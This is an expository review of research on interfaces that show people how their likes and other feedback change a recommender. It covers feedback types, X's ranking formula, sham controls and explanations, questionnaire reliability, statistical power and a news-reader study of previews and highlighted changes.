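# Showing people how their feedback changes a recommender: effects on perceived transparency, control and trust

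## What happens between a click and the next recommendation

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks the few items a particular person is likely to want from a collection too large to look through. The items may be videos, news articles, shoes, songs or maths exercises. The software chooses them using a profile, which is a stored estimate of the person's interests or, in teaching software, their ability. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 review chapter by Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, describes a prominent family of methods called collaborative filtering. In these methods, the profile holds preferences the person has stated or revealed, and the software compares them with the behaviour of a larger community. For example, someone who likes pasta videos gets the bread videos that other pasta lovers watched.

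People who use a recommender keep giving it information but rarely find out what effect any one piece had. Some interfaces show them, and experiments on those interfaces test whether people then understand the recommender better, feel more in control of it and trust it more.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is any user input that gives a recommender information about the user's preferences. Explicit feedback is given deliberately, such as a star rating, a like or a tap on "Not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as clicking, buying or watching to the end. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a weakness of each. Most users do not rate things, so explicit feedback is scarce, though its meaning is clear. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret, because a click may be an accident,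 a purchase may be a gift, and a user who seems to have ignored a video may never have come across it.

The division between explicit and implicit feedback is less clear once people know that their behaviour affects recommendations. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu. Twenty-one marked posts as "Not interested". Twenty ignored or swiped past posts to influence their feed, and nineteen ran searches for the same reason. Li and colleagues call such behaviour intentional implicit feedback. Studies also classify likes differently. Li and colleagues treat them as implicit feedback because their interviewees mostly gave likes out of appreciation, while *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* counts them as explicit.

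### From a like to a new list

Suppose someone likes a video about carbonara. The platform records the like and updates the person's profile, either immediately or later. In a large modern system, the profile consists mostly of long rows of numbers, called embeddings, without readable labels such as "cooking". When the app next needs a list of recommendations, it gathers candidates, scores each one for this user, sorts them by score and discards the unsuitable ones.

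The social network X allows an unusually close look at these steps, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished timeline to its inputs. When a user opens the "For You" page, the software gathers some 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. For each post a model predicts 15 probabilities: that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one score:

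score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight that X gives to it. Further multipliers then adjust the score. With the default settings in the code, they reduce the score of a reply from a stranger to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, of its original value. Filters remove posts more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen, and the remaining posts are placed among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts.

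The 2025 code left out the weights that X uses, but figures exist for an earlier and a later version. For the algorithm that X made public in 2023, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. It adds that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. A calculation with the 2023 weights and invented probabilities shows how little one like may affect a post's ranking. If the carbonara like raises the predicted chance that this user will like another cooking post from 10 to 14 percent, it adds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 to that post's score. A rival post about football makes up the difference if its predicted chance of a reply is 0.15 percentage points higher, since 0.0015 × 13.5 is also about 0.02. With the lower reply weight, it would still need only 0.4 points.

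Users roughly understand the outline of this process. For *Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler (2020) interviewed ten regular Netflix users, who all described the same four steps: Netflix collects data, infers a profile, compares items or users, and produces recommendations. They were guessing about the details. One woman believed that a hidden link with Facebook fed her friends' tastes into her recommendations. Participants could not work out which of their actions had led to their current recommendations.

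### Why a single input seems to vanish

Part of the trouble is delay, because large platforms train their models on one set of machines and serve recommendations from another. Updates have to be copied between the two, and until they arrive, recommendations are based on the old version of the model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, calculate that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes.

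Some designs avoid this by updating different parts at different speeds. *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) proposes retraining the main model once a week and adjusting a small model for each user after every five interactions, which takes about a tenth of a second. An advertising system in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) recomputes its stored summary of a user's history whenever that user clicks an ad, and once a week for users who don't. The same click may therefore take effect immediately in one system, after four more clicks in another, and after several days in a third. Users notice the delay but can't explain it. Two of Li and colleagues' interviewees had to press "Not interested" several times before they saw fewer similar posts, and one of them decided that the platform was testing her.

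The effect of the like also depends on what else the person does. Somebody who likes the carbonara video but swipes away after three seconds has sent conflicting signals. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran automated accounts on TikTok in January and February 2025. They found that watching a video shaped the feed more than liking it or following its maker, and that the effect grew the longer the account watched. Data the team later requested from TikTok suggested that the platform may have ignored some of the automated likes and follows, so the study may overstate the influence of watching relative to the other two.

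Even a change that the user notices is weak evidence that their feedback had an effect, because the list would have changed anyway. New videos arrive, old ones drop out, and much of the feed is unrelated to the user's tastes. An earlier study summarised by Mosnar and colleagues estimated that only 30 to 50 percent of TikTok videos reflect a user's interests and interactions. Researchers therefore run a second account alongside the first for comparison. Mosnar and colleagues also ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, to measure how much two feeds differ even when the behaviour is the same. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned accounts on the TikTok mobile app by replaying their viewing history. They could then compare the effects of skipping cooking videos and marking them "Not interested" on the same account.

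An ordinary user has no duplicate account to compare against and keeps no copy of yesterday's feed. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* that when a list merely refreshes, users can tell what changed only if they remember what was there before.

### Explanation, steering control, impact display

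An interface can respond to this in three easily confused ways. One is an explanation, which gives a reason for a single recommended item. After the carbonara like, the app might label a new video "Because you liked a pasta recipe," much as Amazon uses "Because you bought" labels. The explanation doesn't show what else the like added to the recommendations or what it displaced. It also doesn't always give the real cause. Jannach and colleagues note that some systems choose an item by one method and generate a plausible justification for it by another.

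The app might instead offer a slider from "less cooking" to "more cooking". This is a steering control, an interface element for changing recommendations directly. But if the user moves the slider and the feed looks much the same, they still can't tell what effect their input had, just as they couldn't after the like.

An impact display shows how an input changed, or would change, the recommendations or the profile. After the like, it might highlight three baking videos that have entered the list and grey out two football clips that are leaving it, or show the user's estimated interest in cooking rising from 20 to 26 percent. It can accompany an ordinary like as well as a slider.

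Experiments often test the three together. Participants in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) rated an experimental interface far above their existing recommenders on both transparency and control, but they rated the interface as a whole, so the scores cannot show which part raised them. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (Ooge, Dereu and Verbert, 2023) separated the parts by giving one group of pupils a slider, another the slider and a chart of its impact, and a third neither.

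### Five outcomes that can come apart

Studies of these interfaces report several outcomes that sound alike. The carbonara viewer shows how each could rise while the others stay put.

| Outcome | Meaning | How it could rise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | How far users say they understand why they get their recommendations | A label credits the pasta like, and the viewer is satisfied, although the video came up for another reason |
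| Objective understanding | How well users can correctly predict or explain what the system does, as shown by a test | The viewer correctly predicts that watching to the end will bring more cooking than a like will, yet says the feed baffles her |
| Perceived control | How far users feel they can influence the recommendations | A cooking slider with nothing behind it leaves the viewer feeling in charge |
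| Actual control | How far an input really changes the recommendations in the intended direction | Likes do bring more cooking videos, but too slowly for the viewer to notice |
| Trust | A user's willingness to rely on the system | The recipes keep turning out well, so the viewer cooks whatever comes up and never asks why |

Several of these gaps have appeared in practice. TikTok's explanations, for example, may make its recommendations seem transparent while leaving people mistaken about why they received them. In a study that Mosnar and colleagues review, TikTok gave automated accounts reasons that cited things the accounts had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

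TikTok's "Not interested" button has the opposite problem. Kaplan and colleagues tested it in fifteen runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and found that it reduced the topic in the feed, usually more than skipping videos did. Yet users in earlier studies complained that the button does not work. Both can be true, because many people may never find the button in the share menu or behind a long press, and many accounts that later went back to watching a topic soon saw a great deal of it again. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that a change large enough for an audit to detect may still be smaller than the user expected.

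Perceptions can differ from the facts in the other direction too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites an experiment that let people adjust the diversity of their feed, and found no correlation between the feed's actual diversity and how diverse they thought it was. Schnabel and colleagues cite evidence that having feedback controls can make people more satisfied even if the controls do nothing, which is why some experiments include a sham control for comparison. Improving one outcome can also worsen another. In work by Tsai and Brusilovsky that Ngo and colleagues discuss, explanations made a recommender more transparent but could lower users' sense of control, perhaps because the interface overloaded them.

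Trust is the hardest of the five to define. Some researchers measure it with a single question. Others, as Ooge and colleagues explain, treat it as several beliefs about the system's competence (it does its job well), benevolence (it serves the user's interests) and integrity (it is honest). Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Our viewer may think the app is very good at finding recipes and still suspect it of favouring sponsored ones. Nearly all of the ten Netflix users had similar doubts, typically that Netflix favours its own productions. More trust is not always better, since people can trust a system more than it deserves.

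### Why seeing the effect might matter

People judge whether they caused something largely by whether a matching result promptly follows their action, as when they flip a switch and a light comes on. Liking a video in a feed usually doesn't produce such a clear result, because the effect appears late, if at all, and is mixed with changes that have other causes.

Schnabel and colleagues argue for impact displays because they make the system's response immediate and visible. Immediacy links the user's action to the reaction in time, and visibility lets the user see what the reaction was. They expected both to help, partly because older research had found that slow responses make people less satisfied and less productive. They also drew on the design theorist Donald Norman, who describes people as ending every action by checking whether it had the desired result. Norman calls the problem a gulf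 of evaluation when the outcome differs from what the user's picture of the system predicted, and a gulf of execution when that picture misleads the user about how to get something done. Ngo and colleagues found both among their Netflix users. An impact display addresses the gulf of evaluation directly, but it helps with the gulf of execution only if people learn from what they see and act differently next time.

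The argument is plausible, but it is mainly about users' impressions. If an app highlighted three cooking videos after every like, viewers would feel strongly that they had caused those recommendations, even if the app would have shown all three anyway. A gain in perceived control is therefore not evidence of a gain in actual control, which has to be measured separately. An accurate display carries a different risk, because it may show users that their like changed very little.

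Designers have tried four kinds of impact display. The first marks changes in the recommendation list. In Schnabel and colleagues' news reader, for example, hovering over the like button shows which articles a like would add or remove. The second charts changes in the user's profile, such as a pupil's estimated level in maths. In the third, the recommendations update live as the user drags a slider or edits the profile, so the list itself shows the effect. The fourth is a log covering days or weeks. Li and colleagues, for instance, suggest a dashboard that would tell users how often they had skipped a certain kind of content and how their feed had changed as a result.

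## How studies measure transparency, control and trust

Researchers testing any of these displays must decide what to record and what to compare it with. Most studies use a questionnaire that people fill in shortly after they first encounter the interface. The wording of the questions matters a good deal, because someone who has changed their feed and someone who has only noticed a slider may give the same answer.

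### What a questionnaire captures

Participants usually rate how strongly they agree with statements, often on a scale of 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings of statements that concern the same thing. Many studies of recommenders borrow statements from ResQue, a questionnaire published by Pearl Pu and Li Chen in 2010. Its transparency statements concern whether users understand why the system recommended something. In a 2023 experiment with maths exercises, Ooge and colleagues drew three measures of control from ResQue: overall control, preference elicitation (telling the system what one wants) and preference revision (correcting it afterwards). Pupils' answers on elicitation and revision correlated strongly, at 0.68, but their answers on overall control were nearly unrelated to either. The researchers suspect that pupils interpreted the questions about overall control differently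 because they were so broad.

A transparency rating has a similar weakness. Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, asked pupils whether the maths platform Wiski "gives enough explanation" of why it picked an exercise. Pupils can agree even if they want no explanation or misunderstood the one they got. Two of the 13 pupils who were given no explanation seemed to believe they had received one.

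Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, measured perceived control of a Twitter feed with two statements. One was "I felt in control". The other attributed the feed to forces the person couldn't control, so disagreement counted as control. If both statements captured the same feeling, answers to them should agree closely, but they correlated at only 0.36. The study's two statements about satisfaction correlated at 0.66. A standard formula converts such a correlation, r, into the reliability of the combined score, meaning the share of its variation that isn't noise:

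reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

This gives about 0.80 for satisfaction and 0.53 for control, where researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that "in control" meant two things to their participants. Some who left the slider alone may have meant that they could change the feed, while those who used it may have meant that they had done so. Impact displays show people that they have changed their recommendations but add little to their ability to change them, so a question that mixes the two meanings could miss a real effect of the display.

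### Trust as one answer or several

Ooge, Kato and Verbert measured trust in both of the usual ways, with a single question and with a longer questionnaire. The single question was whether pupils agreed with the statement "I trust Wiski to recommend me math exercises". The longer questionnaire had eleven statements, adapted from a validated questionnaire: five on competence (such as whether Wiski can estimate the pupil's level), three on benevolence and three on integrity.

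The single question is quick to answer, but each respondent decides what "trust" means. The longer version can show which belief has changed, but it takes more time and relies on the researchers' list covering what matters to users. In the 2022 data, answers to the single question correlated strongly with integrity (a rank correlation of 0.72) and competence (0.68), but only weakly with perceived transparency (0.16). Pupils who found the recommendations well explained were therefore not much more likely to say that they trusted them.

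This complicates the common practice of including perceived transparency in a trust score. The study also calculated a "multidimensional trust" score by averaging three components, which were the three beliefs taken together, the intention to return to the platform, and perceived transparency. Because transparency makes up a third of the score, a display that raises perceived transparency by 1.5 points and changes nothing else still raises the trust score by 0.5. The 2023 experiment used the same kind of average, so readers need to consider its trust result alongside the separate components.

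Neither version measures whether the system deserves trust. A researcher could test this by including some plainly unsuitable recommendations and checking whether people who report high trust still reject them. Both studies also measured trust within a single school session, and several pupils in the 2023 study said they had not used the platform long enough to judge it.

### What people do and what they can predict

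Researchers have used clicks, time on a page, return visits and accepted recommendations as indirect signs of trust. Logs of behaviour avoid the problem of wording, but one action can have many motives. Pupils on Wiski mostly chose the first of the three exercises it offered, perhaps because they trusted the recommendation, or only because the first exercise was nearest and a bad choice had no consequences. In the news reader that Schnabel and colleagues built, a log of hovers over the like button shows how often people had the preview in front of them but not whether they understood it. Counts of likes are also hard to interpret, because a display that changes what people expect a like to do may also change why they give one.

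The design people like best can also differ from the one that most affects their behaviour. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tested redesigned TikTok feeds using self-reports, logs and participants' estimates of how long they had spent. Participants most liked the version that split the feed into pages, although its measured effects were relatively subtle. A study that asked only for preferences would therefore have ranked the designs differently from one that used only the measurements.

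To measure objective understanding, researchers need a test with right answers. They might show the carbonara viewer a feed, ask which of four videos will disappear if she taps "Not interested" on a football clip, and then run the recommender to check. Someone who guesses on eight such questions will get two right on average, and six or more about 0.4 percent of the time. The display has to be off during the test, because a preview would show the answer and the score would then measure whether people can read the screen.

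Few questionnaires come close to this. Ooge and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 transparency result relies on self-reported understanding and recommend adding tasks that test actual understanding. Prediction also seems to matter to users. In *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for shaping one's own social media feed, people cared more about being able to foresee the result of an action, and then see it, than about how many controls they had.

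Researchers who run the recommender themselves can measure actual control without relying on human judgement. They can compute two lists from the same moment, one with the user's input and one without it, and count the differences. They can then compare that count with the questionnaire answers to see whether people feel more control when they have more.

### Which comparison isolates the display

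Suppose an app has a slider for cooking videos and a panel that highlights the videos added each time someone moves the slider. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the app and ask how much control they felt. In this invented example, the average rating is 4.0 out of 7 with no slider, 4.5 with the slider alone, 4.7 with the slider and a sham panel that highlights random videos, and 5.0 with the slider and the real panel.

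| Versions compared | What differs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Slider alone, no slider | The steering control | 0.5 |
| Slider with real panel, no slider | The control and the display together | 1.0 |
| Slider with real panel, slider alone | The display | 0.5 |
| Slider with real panel, slider with sham panel | The accuracy of the display | 0.3 |

The third row isolates the display's effect, which is 0.5 points. Studies that compare a complete new interface with a plain one can report only the second row, which would make the display's effect look twice as large here. The fourth row splits the 0.5 points into 0.2 from having any panel to look at and 0.3 from what the real panel shows.

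To find out whether the panel helps, researchers also need to compare the slider with the panel directly against the slider alone. Comparing each with no slider isn't enough. Even if only the slider with the panel scores significantly higher than no slider, the slider alone could have fallen just short of significance, and the difference between the two could be tiny.

The sham panel is there because people tend to rate a system more highly when they expect it to help them. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2024) contrast conventional user studies, which compare a working feature with no feature and may pick up this placebo effect, with studies that compare the feature with a sham. The sham has to be convincing. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) argues that a comparison group rules out expectations as the cause only if its members expect as much improvement as the people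 who get the real treatment. A panel with obviously random highlights would not meet that requirement.

Researchers can test how much the feeling of control depends on actual control by using a sham slider, which stays on the screen but doesn't affect the recommendations. An especially informative experiment would give people either a working or a sham slider, each with or without an accurate display of its effects. The display should raise perceived control when the slider works and lower it when the slider is a sham. If it raised perceived control equally for both, people would be responding to the display's presence rather than its contents.

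### Different people, the same people, or before and after

In a between-subjects design, each person uses only one version. Participants cannot easily guess which version the researchers favour because they have nothing to compare theirs with, although Ooge and colleagues worried that pupils in the same classroom might notice a neighbour's different screen. A drawback is that people differ widely in how they use a rating scale, which can hide a small effect.

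A within-subjects design removes much of that variation by having everyone use every version. If 24 people each rate two interfaces, and the correlation between their two ratings is 0.5, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. For a between-subjects study with 48 people, half on each interface, the difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

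When the same people try two versions, the first can affect how they judge the second. *PILOT* gave ten people a simpler and a fuller set of feed controls, in different orders. Of the five who started with the fuller set, four preferred it, and four named a feature they missed when it disappeared, such as highlighting within posts or explanations. Of the five who started with the simpler set, three preferred that one. Seven of the ten therefore preferred the set they tried first. Ten people are too few to show how strong this tendency is, and Hsu and colleagues found almost no effect of order when they tested for it. Still, a study that always showed the display second could not separate the display's effect from the effect of order.

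Before-and-after designs are weaker. If an app adds highlighted changes in March and users report more control in April than in February, the cause may be the display, but it may also be a better algorithm, the feature's novelty or the departure of annoyed users. The first survey can also affect answers to the second by making people think about control. Because asking about expectations can alter them, Hsu and colleagues chose not to ask participants what they expected of the slider. An earlier measurement is still useful when researchers then randomly assign who gets the display, because they can use it to adjust for initial differences.

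### What 24 people per group can detect

Many experiments on these interfaces are small, which matters most when they find nothing. The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power. With two groups of n people each, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power for a difference of roughly

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

where d is in standard deviations, 1.96 is the cut-off for the test and 0.84 is the margin that brings power to 80 percent. With 24 people per group, d = 2.80 × 0.289, or about 0.8. If ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the display would have to raise the average by nearly a full point.

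Smaller effects would usually go undetected. A true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would reach significance only about 40 percent of the time, and one of 0.3 about one time in six. Reaching significance 80 percent of the time would take about 64 people per group for a difference of 0.5 and 175 for one of 0.3.

An unreliable questionnaire also lowers a study's power. Suppose the display raises the feeling of control by 0.8 standard deviations, but the questionnaire has the reliability of 0.53 calculated above. Noise widens the spread of scores, so the measured difference shrinks to 0.8 × √0.53, or about 0.58 standard deviations, and power falls from about 80 to about 50 percent.

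People who ignore the control dilute the measured effect further. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reports that most users never touch recommender controls. In Hsu and colleagues' main experiment, only about 30 percent of the people who had a slider or button used it. If a display raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations for that 30 percent and did nothing for the rest, the group average would rise by only 0.24. Comparing only the people who used the control recovers the larger effect but loses the benefit of random assignment, because those people may have cared more about control to begin with.

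The 2023 maths experiment, with 22 to 25 pupils in each group, found no significant difference in overall perceived control. This is decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one, because even if two groups of 24 had the same average, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to +0.6 standard deviations. A significant result from so small a study should also be read with caution, since only an unusually large observed difference could reach significance.

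### A slider that shuffled the feed

The best-known evidence that people can like a control that doesn't work comes from *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues. They built an experimental social media feed and used it in an interview study and an online study. Some participants had settings that worked, and others had settings that behaved randomly. One setting was a slider for the popularity of the posts, and its sham version shuffled the posts instead. The sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a 7-point scale compared with no slider.

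The interviews suggest how this could happen. When the feed didn't match the setting, people often blamed themselves, whether the controls worked or were random. They also came up with reasons why an unsuitable post fitted the setting. On existing platforms, the controls had little effect on people's satisfaction, and users often improvised, for example by scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

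The study's main result is about satisfaction with the feed, not trust or perceived control, and it doesn't extend to every feature that gives users a say. In the doctoral dissertation *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that letting users appeal moderation decisions did not make the system seem fairer or more trustworthy to them.

Hsu and colleagues, whose team included Vaccaro, retested the effect in 2023 on a much larger scale. Their main experiment used a sample of American adults recruited from randomly chosen addresses. After the removal of careless responses and some other cases, 762 people remained. Each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds in one of five versions:

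- no setting, with posts in order of time (66 people)
- no setting, with posts in random order (66)
- a working popularity slider (254)
- a sham slider that shuffled the feed and showed a different seventh of it at each position (226)
- a button that only swapped the first two threads (150)

The large effect did not replicate. The widest gap in satisfaction between any two versions was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, with a 96 percent probability that the true gap was below 0.45. This result rules out an effect close to the original one-point difference, which a null result from 24 people per group could not do. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users copied more of the 2018 design and also found only small differences.

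One possible reason is that the sham slider had a real use in 2018. Participants then saw ten posts at a time and had to move the slider to see more, whereas the 2023 feed scrolled endlessly. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from the extra posts and not from an illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a 2021 report of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, gives a broader reason for caution, because choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted.

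People who moved a slider still tended to feel slightly more in control, and the sham slider increased perceived control at least as much as the working one. Using the sham raised the estimated probability of a high control rating from 8 to 12 percent. Both sliders changed the feed immediately, and in a minute of browsing participants apparently could not tell, or did not mind, that the sham's changes had nothing to do with popularity. An impact display makes such changes easier to notice. In a study without a sham, higher perceived control could therefore come from seeing the screen change, whatever the input actually did.

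### An explanation that explained nothing

Ooge, Kato and Verbert applied the same logic to explanations. In their study, 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 each solved five exercises on the Wiski platform. After each exercise, the platform recommended three more, and pupils could pick one of these or go back and choose for themselves. Each pupil was randomly assigned to one of three versions.

Twelve pupils got a real explanation. It included a statement that the exercise matched their level, a prediction of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many attempts similar pupils had needed. Another twelve got a sham explanation, which said only that Wiski's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The remaining 13 saw the recommendations without an explanation. All the pupils then answered 19 questions on a 7-point scale.

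Real explanations raised perceived transparency most clearly. If pupils who received real explanations are paired at random with pupils who received none, those with real explanations gave the higher transparency rating in about 84 percent of pairs (p = 0.002), where 50 percent would mean no difference. For the combined trust score, it was 76 percent (p = 0.014). Real explanations also led to higher ratings than sham explanations, in 71 percent of pairs for transparency and 77 percent for combined trust. On the single trust question, however, ratings with real explanations were not significantly higher than in either of the other groups, and the sham group's ratings were, if anything, higher.

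The sham explanation didn't significantly improve any rating over no explanation. It came closest on perceived transparency (p = 0.099), and the group that saw it gave the lowest median ratings of the three for competence and integrity. Several pupils noticed that the sentence was empty, though others were satisfied with it. In a 2019 experiment, Eiband and colleagues had found that empty explanations could produce about as much trust as real ones. The 2022 study is weak evidence against that result because, with only 12 or 13 pupils per group, it could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation. Its positive findings are also fragile, because it tested real explanations only for improvement and did so across eight overlapping outcomes. After a strict correction for multiple testing, only the transparency gain over no explanation would remain significant.

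Pupils who saw the sham explanation, a sentence with no information, accepted more recommendations than pupils who saw no explanation (p = 0.039), as did pupils who saw real explanations (p = 0.007). If the researchers had used acceptance as their measure of trust, they would have concluded that the sham explanation builds trust, but they found no sign of this in the questionnaire responses.

For an impact display, an equivalent sham might be a panel that appears after every like and reads "We have updated your recommendations", without showing what changed. If people then accept more of the recommendations, the acknowledgement alone may explain the increase. A panel that lists the three baking videos added because of the like would have to outperform the sham, ideally on a test of whether viewers can predict how their next like will change their recommendations.

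## Previewing and highlighting changes in the recommendation list

The recommendation list can itself show the effect of a user's input if the interface marks the items that the input adds or removes. Schnabel and colleagues tested this in 2020 with their news reader, in a small laboratory study and a much larger online one. They varied when the list responded to a like and whether it highlighted the changes. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison, so most of the evidence for previews still comes from these two studies.

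### Seven versions of one news reader

The reader offered 684 articles from Lifehacker, a blog of everyday and productivity tips. In the main panel, people could browse and open articles, like them, and save them to a reading list with a "Read later" button. A smaller panel headed "Recommended for you" showed four more articles. Participants imagined they were at an airport and had five minutes to collect reading for a flight without internet, while a timer counted down. Because saving had its own button, the only reason to like an article in the task was to change the four recommendations.

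Only the recommendation panel differed between versions. Its timing had four settings:

- **Preview:** holding the mouse over a like button shows the list that a click would produce, and moving away brings the old list back.
- **Instant:** the list updates as soon as the user clicks.
- **Delayed:** the list updates after every three new likes.
- **Never:** the panel always shows the same four articles, the ones with the most comments on Lifehacker.

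The researchers also varied whether changes to the list were highlighted. In the plain setting, the new list replaced the old one without any marking. In the highlighted setting, new articles appeared in yellow, and articles being removed turned grey with a line through them. After a click, these marks faded within seconds. Preview, instant and delayed updates each came in a plain and a highlighted form. The version whose list never changed had only a plain form, which made seven versions in all.

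Schnabel and colleagues note that all of these timings except the preview are common in commercial services.

### What a like does to four slots

The recommender compared articles by their text, since the researchers had no record of other people's reading to learn from. They turned each article into a vector, here a row of 50 numbers, using latent semantic indexing. This technique places articles close together if they use words that tend to occur together. The software then calculated how alike two articles x and y were by their cosine similarity:

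similarity = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means only their direction matters. For example, the vectors might have just two numbers, one for cooking and one for travel. An article on salmon canapés might be (4, 1), one on picnics (3, 1) and one on packing a suitcase (1, 4). The similarity is almost 1 between canapés and picnics, but only 8/17, or about 0.47, between canapés and packing.

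For each article a user had liked, the software found the most similar other articles. It then added one match for each liked article, then another for each, until all four slots were full. In the example below, a user likes articles A to E in that order. The closest match to A is a1, the next closest is a2, and so on.

| Liked so far | Panel | Enters | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 a2 a3 a4 | – | – |
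| A, B | a1 b1 a2 b2 | b1, b2 | a3, a4 |
| A, B, C | a1 b1 c1 a2 | c1 | b2 |
| A, B, C, D | a1 b1 c1 d1 | d1 | a2 |
| A, B, C, D, E | a1 b1 c1 d1 | nothing | nothing |

Liking B changes two slots, liking C changes one, and liking E changes none, although the user does the same thing each time. The result for E depends on the oldest like taking its turn first, and Schnabel and colleagues don't give the order. If the newest went first, liking E would replace a1 with e1. In either order, each like shares four slots with all the earlier ones, so an accurate display will tend to show later likes changing less.

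The table also shows that liking an article can remove others the user wants. Suppose B is about packing and b2 is a checklist the user meant to save next. Liking C, an article about houseplants, removes the checklist, although the user has said nothing against packing. Such unrequested changes, or instability, are hard to avoid in a short list because each new article has to replace another.

The recommender ran in each participant's browser and could compute the next list as soon as the participant hovered over the button. Clicking the button then produced the same list shown in the preview. A preview on a large platform would be less reliable, because new posts would arrive before the user's next visit.

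### What eleven people preferred

Eleven employees of a large technology company, with an average age of 43, took part in the laboratory study. Each did the airport task four times, with different articles in each round, while thinking aloud. In the first three rounds, they used the preview, instant and delayed versions in random order, either all with highlighting or all without it. In the fourth round, the researchers kept the timing from the third but added highlighting if it had been absent and removed it if it had been present.

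Eight of the eleven participants preferred the preview, two preferred instant updates and one preferred delayed updates. Nine liked delayed updates least. Nine preferred highlighted changes to a plain refresh.

People liked the preview mainly because it let them see what a like would do before they committed to it. Schnabel and colleagues say this relieved decision anxiety, the fear that a like will permanently steer recommendations in the wrong direction. One participant had the same fear about services they used in daily life, where liking a single hip hop song might lead the system to treat them as a hip hop fan. Some participants also said that the preview made them feel better informed about how the system was interpreting them.

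Several people who saw the plain refresh could not tell whether anything had changed. Highlighting showed them that the system had responded and which articles were new.

If the eleven participants had chosen among the three timings at random, there would have been only about a 0.9 percent chance of eight or more picking the preview. The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 90 percent for the share of similar people who would prefer the preview. The participants had also just tried the alternatives, which may have affected their choices. One who started with the preview asked for "the hover feature" back on reaching the delayed version, but someone who had never seen a preview might not have missed it.

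All of Schnabel and colleagues' findings on perceived control and transparency come from these eleven people. They concluded that previews increased feelings of control and that highlighting made the system seem more transparent. They based both conclusions on themes in what participants said aloud, not on questionnaire scores. The survey in the online study covered age, gender and use of news sites, and included a question to catch careless respondents. Neither study measured trust, which the researchers leave for longer studies.

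### What 567 people did

The researchers recruited 604 people for the online study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of the seven versions. After they removed people who failed the attention check or clicked implausibly fast, 567 valid responses remained, about 81 per version. The results cover only participants' behaviour.

Schnabel and colleagues found that people who held the mouse over a like button for at least a second were significantly less likely to click it with previews than with instant or delayed updates. In most versions, a large majority of these hovers ended in a click. The researchers interpret the lower rate with previews as greater selectivity, and the laboratory participants did describe peeking at the result and then deciding against the like.

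Part of the difference, however, comes from the design, because users hover to open the preview. Suppose people like five articles in both versions, but hover over six like buttons with instant updates and eight with previews. The share of hovers that end in a like falls from 83 to 63 percent, although the number of likes is the same. The actual like counts fit this explanation. Schnabel and colleagues say in their discussion that preview users clicked like more often, but they found no statistically significant difference between the preview, instant and never versions. Previews may have led people to consider more articles for each like, without changing how many likes they gave.

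People with previews were also more likely to open, save or hover over a recommended article within three seconds of the list changing. This suggests that people approved updates they found useful, but it also reflects the fact that preview users had already seen the new list before they approved the update. Highlighting raised these interactions slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

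The largest difference was in the number of likes. People gave about 4.8 likes on average when the list updated instantly or never changed. In the two delayed versions, they averaged 7.5 and 8.5.

### Likes used as levers

A company that judged the seven versions by counting likes would have chosen delayed updates, but nine of the eleven laboratory participants liked that timing least. Their comments explain the contradiction. One person clicked like hoping to change the recommendations. Another felt obliged to click because the system needed more clicks before it would do anything, and a third said that liking was the only way to get new suggestions.

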